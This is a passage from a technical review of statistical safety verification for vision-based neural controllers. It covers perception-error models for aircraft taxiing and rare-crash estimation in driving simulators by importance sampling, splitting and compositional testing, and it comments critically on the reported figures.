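In the two-state example, suppose that half of all days are bright and the network makes no errors on them, while on dark days it errs twice as often as average. The average error probabilities are still 0.1 and 0.2. But the aircraft leaves the taxiway within ten steps with probability 48.8% on a dark day, so the average over all days is 24.4%, compared with 15.6% in the original chain. Over very long runs, the original chain overestimates the risk, because in it the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway with certainty, while the real aircraft never leaves it on bright days.

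A persistent error can also be more harmful than a random one of the same size. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) gives the steering angle for a small version of TaxiNet as $-0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta$, where $\hat p$ is the estimated position and $\hat\theta$ the estimated heading. The aircraft settles where both estimates are zero. If the network places the aircraft 2 meters too far to the right throughout a run, the aircraft settles 2 meters to the left of the centerline, which exceeds Boeing's 1.5-meter limit. If the error switches randomly between left and right at every step, the corrections largely cancel out, even though the table of error probabilities can be identical in both cases.

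Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, used the TaxiNet data to test how light affects the network. It classified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. The researchers also calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centerline during two stretches of 20 steps each. The table gives the worst case when the aircraft starts centered and straight with probability at least 0.9.

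| First stretch | Second stretch | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled images | Pooled images | 30.7% |

The pooled model, which in effect resamples the lighting at every step, overstates the risk in constant bright light tenfold and badly understates it in constant darkness. Its estimate happens to be reasonable as an average over both conditions. The accuracy figures imply that about 57% of the images were dark, and weighting the risks in the two constant conditions by their share of the images gives roughly 33%. But an airport deciding whether to use the system at dusk needs the separate figures.

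More images would not solve this problem. A 95% interval for heading accuracy, calculated from all 11,108 images, runs from about 69% to 71%. It excludes both the bright and dark values because it only accounts for sampling error.

### Making the error probabilities more cautious

Later work replaced the single error probabilities with intervals. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, point out that the error rate can also vary within a state. If one state covers all distances between 20 and 30 meters, a detector may miss far more obstacles at one end than at the other. They widened the intervals to allow for this and tested the method in CARLA on an emergency braking system that uses the object detector YOLO11. In the experiments, their safety estimates were cautious enough, unlike those of simpler methods.

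Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, added a check for new environments. They collect new images there and calculate, for each state, the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. They summarize the results with the median over all states, because states with little data would otherwise dominate. Nearly half of the states, including the dangerous ones, could fit worse than the median suggests. Their model also samples the environment anew at every step.

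Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, distinguish two kinds of change after testing. A new steering program changes how often the aircraft visits each state, but the error probabilities for each state remain valid. New light or weather can change those probabilities. Their shield, which blocks unsafe actions while the system runs, allows the probabilities to vary from step to step, but only within the measured intervals.

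### Predicting safety while the car drives

Most of the methods above estimate safety before the controller goes into use. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) instead trained networks to predict, from the most recent camera images, the chance that the system will be in a safe state a given number of frames later. The networks need neither the system's exact state nor a model of how it moves.

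The tests covered three systems that steered from images: a simulated racing car that had to stay on the track, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and the Donkey Car, a small physical car that had to keep to its lane.

Neural networks often give probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1. Calibration corrects them so that when the predicted chance of safety is 80%, the system turns out safe about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error measures the remaining gap by grouping similar predictions and averaging the difference between the predicted chance and the observed share of safe outcomes. The table shows this error for one of the simpler predictors at the longest range tested.

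| System | Frames ahead | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 180 | 0.139 | 0.009 |
| Cart and pole | 30 | 0.739 | 0.006 |
| Donkey Car | 90 | 0.280 | 0.075 |

The physical car was the hardest to calibrate. For some other predictors, the error at 90 frames stayed above 0.2 even after calibration.

Mao and colleagues then used conformal inference, as in the lane-keeping maps, to put an error bound on each group of predictions. The bounds averaged 0.092 for the racing car, 0.041 for the cart and 0.063 for the Donkey Car. Mao and colleagues aimed for bounds that hold 95% of the time, and on test data the bounds held 96.2%, 96.1% and 98.5% of the time, respectively.

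The guarantee covers the average over a group of moments, so one moment in the group may still be far more dangerous than another. If a group has an average prediction of 0.80 and a bound of 0.09, its true share of safe outcomes should lie between 0.71 and 0.89. The guarantee applies only to data like those used to set the bounds, so a new track would require new data.

A predictor can be well calibrated without being useful. If a car is safe at 95% of moments, a predictor that always outputs 0.95 is perfectly calibrated but can't identify the unsafe moments. The researchers therefore tested whether the networks could distinguish safe outcomes from unsafe ones. For the racing car, the same simple predictor wrongly labeled 27% of unsafe outcomes as safe at 60 frames and 54% at 180. A more elaborate predictor, which first forecasts how the scene will develop, reduced these figures to 18% and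 36%.

A pre-deployment estimate averages over all the situations in the test, while a running prediction changes with the camera image. The 95% car might always stay safe on straights, which make up 90% of its driving, but have only a 50% chance of staying safe in bends. An engineer can use the average to decide whether to release the controller, and the car could use the running prediction to slow down before a bend. But if the car acts on the prediction, its driving changes and it reaches different situations. The engineer then has to test the controller and the predictor together in new runs, as Michelmore and colleagues did with their warning system.

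## Estimating rare crashes in driving simulators

The taxiing network failed in almost half of its runs, so a few thousand were enough to measure how often. A good highway driver may crash in one run out of 100,000 or fewer, and an error bound of 0.01 is then useless, because it is a thousand times as large as the probability itself. The tester needs a small error relative to $p$, which here stands for the crash probability. With $n$ plain random runs, the relative standard error is

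$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \approx \frac{1}{p\,r^2}.$$

Estimating a crash probability of $p = 10^{-5}$ with a relative standard error of $r = 10\%$ takes ten million runs, about a hundred of which end in a crash. *SCARCE* (2026) gives the same figure for rare failures of current AI systems. A 95% confidence interval of ±10% takes almost four times as many runs. If each run takes a minute, ten million runs take 19 years on one machine.

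Importance sampling needs fewer runs, but the tester first has to know which dangerous conditions to draw more often. The cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting search for these conditions automatically. Both need a measure of how close each run came to a crash. Driving studies mostly use the shortest time to collision during the run. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to touch if they kept moving as they are.

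### The cross-entropy method

To illustrate the cross-entropy method, suppose a simulation has only one random quantity, $x$, which describes how the car ahead changes its speed. $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, and positive values mean braking. The tested car crashes if $x \ge 4$, which has probability $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$.

1. Draw 1,000 values of $x$ from the current sampling distribution $g$, which at first is the original distribution $f$, and simulate each.
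2. Pick the 10% of runs that came closest to a crash. If more than 10% crashed, pick all the crashes.
3. Give each picked run the weight $w_i = f(x_i)/g(x_i)$, and move the mean of $g$ to the weighted average $\sum w_i x_i / \sum w_i$.
4. Repeat until all the picked runs are crashes. Then draw a fresh sample from the final $g$ and calculate the weighted estimate.

In the example, the mean moves from 0 to about 1.76, then to 3.32 and 4.23. Under the last distribution, 59% of runs crash, and each crash has a weight of at most 0.00034. A final sample of 1,000 runs gives a relative standard error of 6.7%. The whole procedure takes 4,000 runs, while plain sampling would need about 7 million for the same precision.

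An ideal sampling distribution would produce only crashes, in proportion to their original probabilities. Every run would then have weight $p$, so a single run would give the exact crash probability. But constructing this distribution requires already knowing $p$. The cross-entropy method instead chooses the sampling distribution $g$ closest to the ideal, using cross-entropy to measure the mismatch between the two distributions.

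### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting keeps the original distribution and reaches the crashes in stages. It writes a rare probability as a product of larger ones. If $m(x)$ is the shortest time to collision and $L_1 > L_2 > \dots > L_K$ are decreasing levels that end at the crash threshold, then

$$P(m < L_K) = P(m < L_1)\,P(m < L_2 \mid m < L_1)\cdots P(m < L_K \mid m < L_{K-1}).$$

In the braking example, the tester simulates 1,000 random values of $x$, keeps the 100 most dangerous runs and replaces the other 900 with copies of them. The tester then changes each copy a little at random, simulates it again, and accepts the change only if the run is still at least as dangerous as the current level. The acceptance rule also accounts for the original probabilities, so likely values of $x$ stay more common than unlikely ones. After several such changes, the copies are spread over the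 dangerous region, and the next stage can begin.

The levels are about $x = 1.28$, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72. The crash rate among runs beyond the last level is 32%, so the estimate is $0.1^4 \times 0.32 = 3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. With ten changes per copy, this takes 37,000 simulations. If the copies were fully independent, the relative standard error would be about 20%. Plain sampling would need over 800,000 runs to match that. But copies of the same run remain similar, so the actual error is larger.

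### A precise estimate of the wrong number

Now suppose the tested car also crashes when $x \le -4$, because the car ahead speeds away and the controller follows it too fast into a bend. Milder acceleration is harmless, so the early rounds produce no results that would move the cross-entropy search in this direction. The true crash probability is now $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$.

The search will almost always end at the same distribution as before, with a mean of 4.23. This distribution produces a value below −4 about once in $10^{16}$ draws, and a run with such a value would have a weight of about 165 billion. The estimator is still unbiased in theory, because that weight would compensate for all the draws that miss this region. In any real sample, the tester sees only braking crashes with small, similar weights and reports $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ with a relative standard error of 6.7%. This estimate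 is half the true value, and its 95% interval does not contain the true value.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proved that an estimate can be too low yet appear precise whenever the sampling distribution misses one of the separate regions where failures occur. In a two-dimensional test problem with two such regions, a simple version of the cross-entropy method found only one. It underestimated the probability by about 50% while reporting a relative error below 5% in most settings. Splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. A cross-entropy search that used a mixture of two normal distributions did well, but the researchers knew there were two regions, and a tester with a black-box controller would not know the number.

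To address this, they estimate an upper bound on the probability of failure. They train a neural network to mark out a region that contains every failure, then use importance sampling to estimate the probability of the whole region. The guarantee holds only if conditions more extreme than those that cause a failure also cause one. Harder braking may meet this requirement, but the bend in the example does not. There, light braking by the car ahead is safer than speeding away, but hard braking is not.

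Weights also become unstable when there are many random quantities, because a run's weight is the product of one ratio per quantity. If the tester shifts $d$ independent normal quantities by $s$ standard deviations each, and the shift is unrelated to crashes, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about $e^{ds^2}$. For 404 quantities, a shift of 0.1 multiplies the variance by 57, and a shift of 0.2 multiplies it by about 10 million.

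Two recent studies address parts of the problem. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) bounds the error of weighted estimates made from a finite number of runs. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a generative model to produce sensor errors that lead to collisions, and scores the model on how often it produces a failure and how much of the full range of failures it covers.

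### A learned highway driver

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the cross-entropy method to two neural highway drivers. One had learned by imitation and relied mainly on lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The other, an end-to-end network, used camera images as well as lidar.

Five other cars shared a 2-kilometer stretch of road modeled on Interstate 80 in California. To make them drive like people, the researchers used filmed highway traffic and generative adversarial imitation learning. In this method, one network drives and a second estimates how likely it is that a piece of driving came from the recordings. The higher the estimate, the more reward the first network earns. The researchers trained several such drivers and fitted a normal distribution to the 404 weights in their last layer.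 Each run used new weights drawn from this distribution, as well as new positions, headings and speeds.

The researchers counted a run as dangerous if its shortest time to collision fell below a threshold. They measured this time from the center of the tested car, so sideswipes gave lower values than front or rear collisions. The lowest thresholds therefore select for sideswipes, and the estimates are not total crash probabilities. The table shows dangerous events per 100,000 runs, with standard errors. Plain sampling used 1.3 million runs for the lidar driver and 50,000 for the camera driver, while the cross-entropy estimates used 100,000 and 50,000, respectively.

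| Driver | Threshold (seconds) | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 0.14 | 1.24 ± 0.31 | 1.98 ± 0.89 |
| Lidar | 0.15 | 8.06 ± 0.79 | 6.61 ± 1.5 |
| Lidar | 0.19 | 133 ± 3.2 | 108 ± 9.5 |
| Lidar | 0.20 | 186 ± 3.8 | 164 ± 14 |
| Camera | 0.22 | 11.3 ± 4.6 | 5.9 ± 1.8 |
| Camera | 0.23 | 20.6 ± 6.2 | 13.0 ± 2.9 |
| Camera | 0.24 | 43.2 ± 9.0 | 19.0 ± 3.1 |
| Camera | 0.25 | 67.5 ± 11.3 | 45.2 ± 13.5 |

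The cross-entropy estimate is lower in seven of the eight rows, and in two of them (0.19 and 0.24) the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. Missed failures would produce this pattern, although the rows for each driver share runs and so are not independent evidence. O'Kelly and colleagues knew that the weights could become unstable, so they restricted the search to small shifts.

The researchers report 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling with the same number of runs. For the lidar driver, the variance of the estimate was 2 to 16 times smaller. These figures leave out the runs used in the search. The lidar search took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, or 500,000 in total. If the researchers had used all 600,000 runs for plain sampling, the standard error at the lowest threshold would have been about 0.5 per 100,000, lower than the 0.89 they got. The camera search needed only 20,000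 runs, so the method did save work at the lowest threshold in that case.

Most of the speed-up over real driving came from the simulator, which ran up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor. The researchers estimated that the simulator and the cross-entropy method together gave a speed-up of 10 to 300 times per processor. The cross-entropy search produced traffic that boxed the car in, with the cars behind it driving about 20% faster than usual. The researchers did not use these failures to improve either driver.

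### OpenPilot

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, tested OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system made by Comma AI. In OpenPilot, neural networks interpret the camera image and a conventional MPC program plans the path. The researchers, who had no connection to the company, ran the system on a highway in CARLA with five other cars and varying weather, for at most 10 seconds per run.

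A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, which includes some extremely near misses. About one run in 10,000 failed, which the paper converts to one failure per 1,250 miles. The paper gives 95% intervals for splitting and for plain sampling, and checks both against 160,000 plain runs. At this failure rate, those runs would contain only about 16 failures, which gives a 95% interval of roughly one per 770 to one per 2,200 miles.

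Splitting reduced the variance up to tenfold for the rarest events, but it was less efficient than plain sampling for events more common than one in 1,000. The researchers then trained a generative model on the failures that splitting had found and used it for importance sampling. This reduced the variance about a hundredfold compared with plain sampling that used as many runs as both stages together.

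The failures fell into four groups, which combined direct sunlight or rain with a high or low speed difference between the cars. The median failure in rain was twice as likely under the traffic model as the median failure in sunlight. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the perception networks correctly output high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planner made little use of this uncertainty and relied on the average estimated position, which had jumped forward, so OpenPilot accelerated into the car. Testing the perception networks or the planner alone would not have revealed this failure.

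Norden and colleagues recommended better vision in bad weather and more cautious planning when the networks are uncertain, but they do not report that Comma AI acted on this. The tests left out the radar that most cars with OpenPilot had and the system that checks whether the driver is watching the road, so the real failure rate may have been lower.

### Two racing networks with the same average score

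Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard levels of splitting with a gradual penalty. The search multiplies the original probability density by

$$e^{-\beta\,\max(0,\; m(x) - \gamma)},$$

where $m(x)$ is now any safety measure and $\gamma$ is the failure threshold. At $\beta = 0$, this is the original distribution. As $\beta$ rises, safe runs become rarer until almost only failures remain. Because the penalty is smooth, the search can use the gradient of $m$ to move toward failures, instead of trying random changes. A neural network also reshapes the space at each stage to make successive distributions overlap more, which reduces the error in the estimated ratio between them.

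Two neural drivers, AttentionAgentRacer and WorldModelRacer, earned almost identical average rewards (903 and 899) over 2 million random tracks in CarRacing, a simple game that shows the track as an image. However, AttentionAgentRacer failed badly, defined as a reward of 150 or less, on about 2.5 tracks in 100,000, compared with 0.95 for WorldModelRacer. Those rates correspond to about 50 and 19 failures in 2 million runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

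Sinha and colleagues also tested a neural controller for an underpowered car that has to get up a hill. Other researchers had proved that this controller reaches the required reward from every starting position in a certain range if the car starts at rest. When Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, the controller failed in 1.6 of every 100,000 runs.

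The table shows each method's typical relative error for the same number of simulations, calculated from the mean squared errors over ten trials.

| Controller | Plain sampling | Splitting | Bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill car | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| WorldModelRacer | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Bridge sampling was the most accurate, but its estimates for the racing networks were still typically off by a third to a half. The errors in those two rows measure only the variation between trials, so they exclude any error shared by all ten. On the hill car, splitting did worse than plain sampling because the failures occupy a thin, curved region in which the copies spread slowly.

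AttentionAgentRacer's failures fell into two groups and WorldModelRacer's into one. The failures occurred mostly on tracks with abrupt changes between consecutive checkpoints. The researchers left the use of such failures to repair a controller for future work.

### Training the traffic to be dangerous

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network to influence the traffic around the tested car. The surrounding cars drive as in recorded traffic nearly all the time, but at critical moments the network sets the probability that the most threatening car makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in.

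Suppose a human driver would cut in at a certain moment with probability 0.0001, and the network raises this to 0.1. If the car cuts in, the run's weight is multiplied by 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. If it does not, the weight is multiplied by 0.9999/0.9 ≈ 1.11. At all other moments the traffic behaves naturally and the weight stays the same, so a run can contain thousands of random decisions without the weights varying too widely.

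The network's reward for a run $x$ is

$$-\mathbb{1}\{\text{crash}\}\; w(x)\; w_b(x),$$

where $w$ is the run's weight under the traffic being trained and $w_b$ its weight under the traffic that generates the training runs. Maximizing the average of this reward minimizes the variance of the crash estimate.

If the network generates its own training runs, it can learn to avoid a certain dangerous move, so the crashes that move causes no longer appear in training or lower its reward. Feng and colleagues found that training traffic this way led to underestimates of the crash rate. They solved the problem by generating all training runs with traffic whose behavior was fixed, with a 0.01 probability of a dangerous move at critical moments.

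Crashes are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on a related task. Dense reinforcement learning therefore discards every moment when the other cars' actions hardly affect the chance of a crash, which removed more than 99% of the data.

In the basic experiment, a car drove 400 meters on a two-lane highway and crashed with probability $p = 1.58 \times 10^{-7}$. Estimating this probability with a 90% confidence interval of ±30% takes $(1.645/0.3)^2/p \approx 1.9 \times 10^8$ runs with plain sampling, which matches the reported number. With the trained traffic, 91,000 runs were enough on average, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was similar at a busy roundabout and fell to about 940 times for 25-kilometer trips.

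These numbers exclude the training, which used 500 processor cores. But the researchers reused the same traffic to test a second driving system and still needed about a thousand times fewer runs. To check for bias, they compared the estimate with 234 million plain runs. That many runs contain only about 37 crashes, too few to show whether the trained traffic was missing, say, a tenth of all crashes.

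### On the test track

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on a 4-kilometer highway loop and on an urban track, both in Michigan. The other cars existed only in the simulator, which sent their positions to the real car by radio. The crash estimates had a 90% interval of ±30% after 156 tests on the highway and 117 on the urban track. Plain sampling would have needed more than 20 million tests at each site, so they report a speed-up of about 100,000 times.

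This speed-up applies to a simplified traffic model, which the researchers used because they expected the realistic one to require around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group. The neural network in this study controlled the traffic, while the car being tested ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, with a conventional planner. The car received the other cars' positions directly, so the tests did not measure how well it recognized them.

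### Crash rates since 2025

The same Michigan group has since built an independent safety test for complete driving systems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, argue that end-to-end networks can fail in routine driving as well as in unusual situations, so a fixed list of hard scenarios is not enough. They cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand. Their test therefore checks basic skills in set scenarios and also uses importance sampling to estimate crashes per mile in simulated traffic.

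Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, report that Autoware.Universe, a newer version of Autoware, showed 6 of 14 basic skills and crashed $3.01 \times 10^{-3}$ times per mile, or about once every 330 miles. They estimate that an average human driver crashes about a thousandth as often. The abstract gives no confidence interval for the crash rate, but the difference is so large that an interval would hardly affect the conclusion.

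An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), describes one of the failures, in which Autoware.Universe stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts. The researchers told the developers, who fixed the fault. None of the older crash-rate studies above reports such a repair.

For the cutting-in part of the skills test, the 2025 version reports that the researchers fitted a distribution to 11,701 recorded cases and sorted the possible situations by how hard the tested car would have to brake. They ran each test case three times and counted any collision as a failure. Three runs of a case without a collision show only that its crash probability is below 63% at 95% confidence, so the skills test can reveal serious weaknesses but can't replace an estimate of the crash rate.

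For end-to-end networks, recent studies mostly report how often the network fails in deliberately difficult scenes. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) added hostile vehicles to 500 recorded driving segments and found that the scores of two end-to-end networks, UniAD and VAD, dropped markedly. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures how often two newer networks, TFv6 and SimLingo, fail in scenarios that the tester specifies. Like other searches for failures, these tests can identify a network's weaknesses but cannot estimate how often it would crash in traffic.

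*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticizes studies that report failure rates without any evidence that the rates reflect real driving. It also describes a set of 52 scenarios of which only 4 were distinct, since the others differed only in objects that didn't affect how the car should drive. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review with practitioners, companies already use methods like splitting but have trouble when scenarios contain many random quantities.

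Engineers can use failures for training even without knowing how often they occur. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) generates scenes that are dangerous for a particular network, then trains that network on them. In closed-loop tests, the collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive. Results improved with every training seed, and normal driving stayed about as good as before.

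Dangerous scenes that were not targeted at a particular network helped SparseDrive but not DiffusionDrive. SparseDrive then collided in 19.1% of tests, and DiffusionDrive in 38.8%. These are collision rates in dangerous test scenes, not crashes per mile in ordinary traffic.

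## Splitting a long scenario into parts

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs, but each run still covers a whole trip, and the result for one route is weak evidence about another. With four kinds of road (straights, intersections, roundabouts and curves), a tester can build 4⁵ = 1,024 routes of five parts each. In compositional testing, the tester runs the controller on each kind of road separately, then calculates the result for a route from the results for its parts.

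Multiplying the pass rates of the parts can give the wrong pass rate for the whole scenario. A car that leaves a straight road at high speed enters the next intersection at high speed, so the result at the intersection depends on how the first part ended.

*Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications* (Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by starting each part from the states in which runs of the previous part had ended. In the test, one car had to stay 5 to 15 meters behind another along a straight road and through an intersection, where the leading car turned left, turned right or went straight. Both cars used conventional controllers, but obstacles at the intersection could confuse the following car's camera system.

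The following car always kept its distance on the straight road, and did so in 91%, 90% and 88% of runs for the three ways through the intersection. Averaging these three gives a combined estimate of about 90%. Simulating the whole route gave 88%, and the difference is within sampling error. The combined estimate took 383 short runs and about two hours, while the whole-route estimate took 639 long runs and six hours.

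This method works only for specifications without memory, which a program can check at each moment without knowing what happened earlier. The runs of each part also depend on which part came before, so a new order of parts requires new runs. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions.

### Carrying the specification across parts

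Suppose a car may brake hard at most once on the whole route. Whether it may brake hard at the intersection then depends on whether it already did so on the straight road before. An automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them during the run, keeps track of this. It needs three states here: no hard braking so far, one instance so far, and two or more, which means failure.

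At the end of each part, the tester notes the automaton's state and continues from it in the next part. The controller does not receive this state, so the state does not affect how the car drives. The tester can therefore record a run through the intersection once and score it twice, first assuming that the car had already braked hard on the straight road and then assuming that it had not.

The method covers safety specifications, which forbid something from happening, and co-safety specifications, which require something to happen. A run can therefore violate a safety specification, or satisfy a co-safety one, at a definite moment.

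### Correcting the start states

Pomalapally and colleagues simulate every part from its own random starts, which differ from the states in which cars arrive from the previous part. They correct for this with importance sampling. If $x_i$ is the start of run $i$ in the second part, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{\hat f(x_i)}{\hat g(x_i)},$$

where $\hat f$ is the estimated density of states at the end of the first part and $\hat g$ that of the starts in the second.

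Both densities have to come from samples. Kernel density estimation places a small bump $K_h$ of width $h$ on each of the $n$ sampled states $x_j$ and averages the bumps:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K_h(x - x_j).$$

Bumps that are too wide blur real differences between states, while bumps that are too narrow make the weights vary widely from one run to the next.

The correction works only if the second part's starting states cover every state in which cars arrive there, so the researchers simulated each kind of road in many shapes, with varied starting speeds and headings.

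### A two-part example

Take the rule about hard braking and a route with a straight road followed by an intersection. On the straight road, 60% of cars never brake hard and 40% do so once. In both groups, 75% arrive at the intersection fast and 25% slow. The tester has simulated the intersection with half the runs starting fast and half slow:

| Start at the intersection | No hard braking | One | Two or more |
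|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Fast | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Fast runs need weight 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 and slow runs 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. A car that has not yet braked hard may do so once, so it passes with probability 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85. A car that has already braked hard may not do so again, and passes with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.525. The probability for the whole route is

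$$0.6 \times 0.85 + 0.4 \times 0.525 = 0.72.$$

Without the weights, the estimate would be 0.80. With the weights but without the automaton, it would be 0.85, because every car would be treated as if it had not braked hard before the intersection. If cars that had braked hard arrived more slowly, the two groups would need separate weights.

A sequence like this is one of three ways to combine parts. In a choice, the car drives one of several parts picked at random, and the tester averages the results. In a shuffle, the car drives all the parts in random order. Three parts have six possible orders, so the result for their shuffle is an average over six sequences.

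### Twenty-eight comparisons in MetaDrive

The researchers tested the method on a neural driving policy that comes with the simulator MetaDrive. According to MetaDrive's *Action and Policy*, a policy in this simulator outputs two numbers between −1 and 1 at each step, one for steering and one for the throttle or brake. Nobody had trained this policy to meet the tested specifications, and the researchers describe it as a placeholder, so its pass rates are useful only for checking the method.

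They paired each of seven routes with each of four specifications on speed and steering, for a total of 28 pairs. For each pair, they compared the combined estimate, from 1,000 runs per part, with a direct estimate from 1,000 runs of the whole route. The table shows the results for a safety specification called Tollgate.

| Route | Direct | Combined | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, intersection | 0.675 | 0.707 | +0.032 |
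| Straight, intersection, straight | 0.652 | 0.690 | +0.038 |
| Straight, roundabout, curve | 0.431 | 0.474 | +0.043 |
| Curve, straight, intersection, straight | 0.567 | 0.621 | +0.054 |
| Curve, intersection, straight, intersection, curve | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.000 |
| Straight, then a choice of curve, intersection or roundabout | 0.980 | 0.958 | −0.022 |
| Straight, then all three shuffled | 0.915 | 0.894 | −0.021 |

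Across all 28 pairs, the average gap between the direct and combined estimates was 0.039. The largest gap was 0.116, on the shuffled route for a co-safety specification called Sustained, where the direct estimate was 0.310 and the combined estimate was 0.426.

By the Hoeffding bound, 1,000 direct runs give an error of at most 0.043 at 95% confidence. Eight of the 28 gaps between the combined and direct estimates are larger than this. The combined estimates also have sampling error, but if it were no greater than the error from 1,000 direct runs, only one or two gaps should exceed 0.043. The pairs share many runs, so the eight large gaps are not independent. Still, the largest gap is about eight standard errors of the direct estimate, so nearly all of it must come from the combined estimate.

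On the five fixed routes, the combined estimates for the two safety specifications exceeded the direct ones in nine of ten cases. An error in this direction makes the car look safer than it is.

Pomalapally and colleagues give no finite-sample bound for the combined estimate. The Hoeffding bound does not cover weighted runs, and here the weights come from estimated densities. An engineer can use the method to find routes worth testing directly, but can't state a confidence level for its result.

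The last two rows of the table also don't fit the first. If the three options are equally likely, a third of the choice routes consist of a straight and an intersection, which pass with probability 0.675. Even if the other two options always passed, the average could not exceed 0.892, but the direct estimate is 0.980. The choice and shuffle routes must have used different versions of the parts from the fixed routes.

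### How much time it saves

In another experiment, the researchers limited both methods to 15 minutes. The combined method produced 14.6 times as many runs on average, because its runs are short and the parts can run in parallel. Its estimates were off by 0.029 on average, compared with 0.039 for direct runs.

This comparison measures each method against its own 1,000-run result, so a combined estimate can count as accurate because it agrees with an earlier combined estimate, even if both are wrong. The combined estimates were also off by 0.039 when measured against the direct 1,000-run results, so they had no advantage.

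The combined method also had 15 minutes for each part, so a route with four kinds of road could use an hour of computing. When the researchers split a single 15-minute budget among the four parts, the average errors were 0.038 and 0.039, each again measured against its own reference.

The combined method saves time by reusing the runs. Testing the five fixed routes directly for 15 minutes each takes 75 minutes. The combined method takes 15 minutes in total for the same routes, and a sixth route made of the same parts adds almost no time.

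The most striking single result is less convincing. For a co-safety specification called V-Shaped on the shuffled route, 15 minutes allowed only 20 direct runs, and their estimate was off by 0.275, against 0.014 for the combined method. After an hour and 76 direct runs, the error was still 0.188. The 1,000-run estimate was 0.325, so about 25 of the 76 runs should have met the specification, but 39 did. A surplus this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand samples. The time limit may have favored runs that finish early, which would bias the sample.

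Watson and colleagues, who also split a trip into stretches in their analysis of TaxiNet in changing light, do obtain a bound. They replace the simulator with a Markov chain and provide proof rules that limit the probability of failure for any order of scenarios, even if the developer doesn't know the order in advance. Under one simple rule, if every scenario starts and ends within the same set of acceptable conditions and fails at most 1% of the time, any ten in a row fail at most 10% of the time. The bound is only as accurate as the Markov chain, and building the chain requires a table of perception errors for each scenario.

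### Splitting the system instead of the route

A tester can also divide the vehicle into components. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this, built on Scenic, the language used to describe the random scenes in the taxiing study.

Each component gets a contract, which consists of an assumption and a guarantee. A run meets the contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. For a laser sensor, the assumption might be that the weather is dry, and the guarantee that the distance reading is off by at most 0.1 meters. A run in the rain meets this contract whatever the sensor returns.

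The tool accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract. The user can run simulations, which give a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds. The tool computes this bound from the Clopper-Pearson interval, which requires the number of runs to be fixed beforehand. The user can also supply a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, or assume that the contract holds with a certain probability.

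The tool combines two contracts by adding the bounds on their failure probabilities. If one holds with probability at least $p_1$ and the other with probability at least $p_2$, both hold with probability at least $p_1 + p_2 - 1$. The confidence levels multiply if the two pieces of evidence are independent.

Vin and colleagues tried this on an emergency braking system and a drone. For both, they proved that the system works in certain scenes if the sensors meet their specifications, so they only had to simulate the other scenes. They compared this with spending the same eight hours simulating all kinds of scenes.

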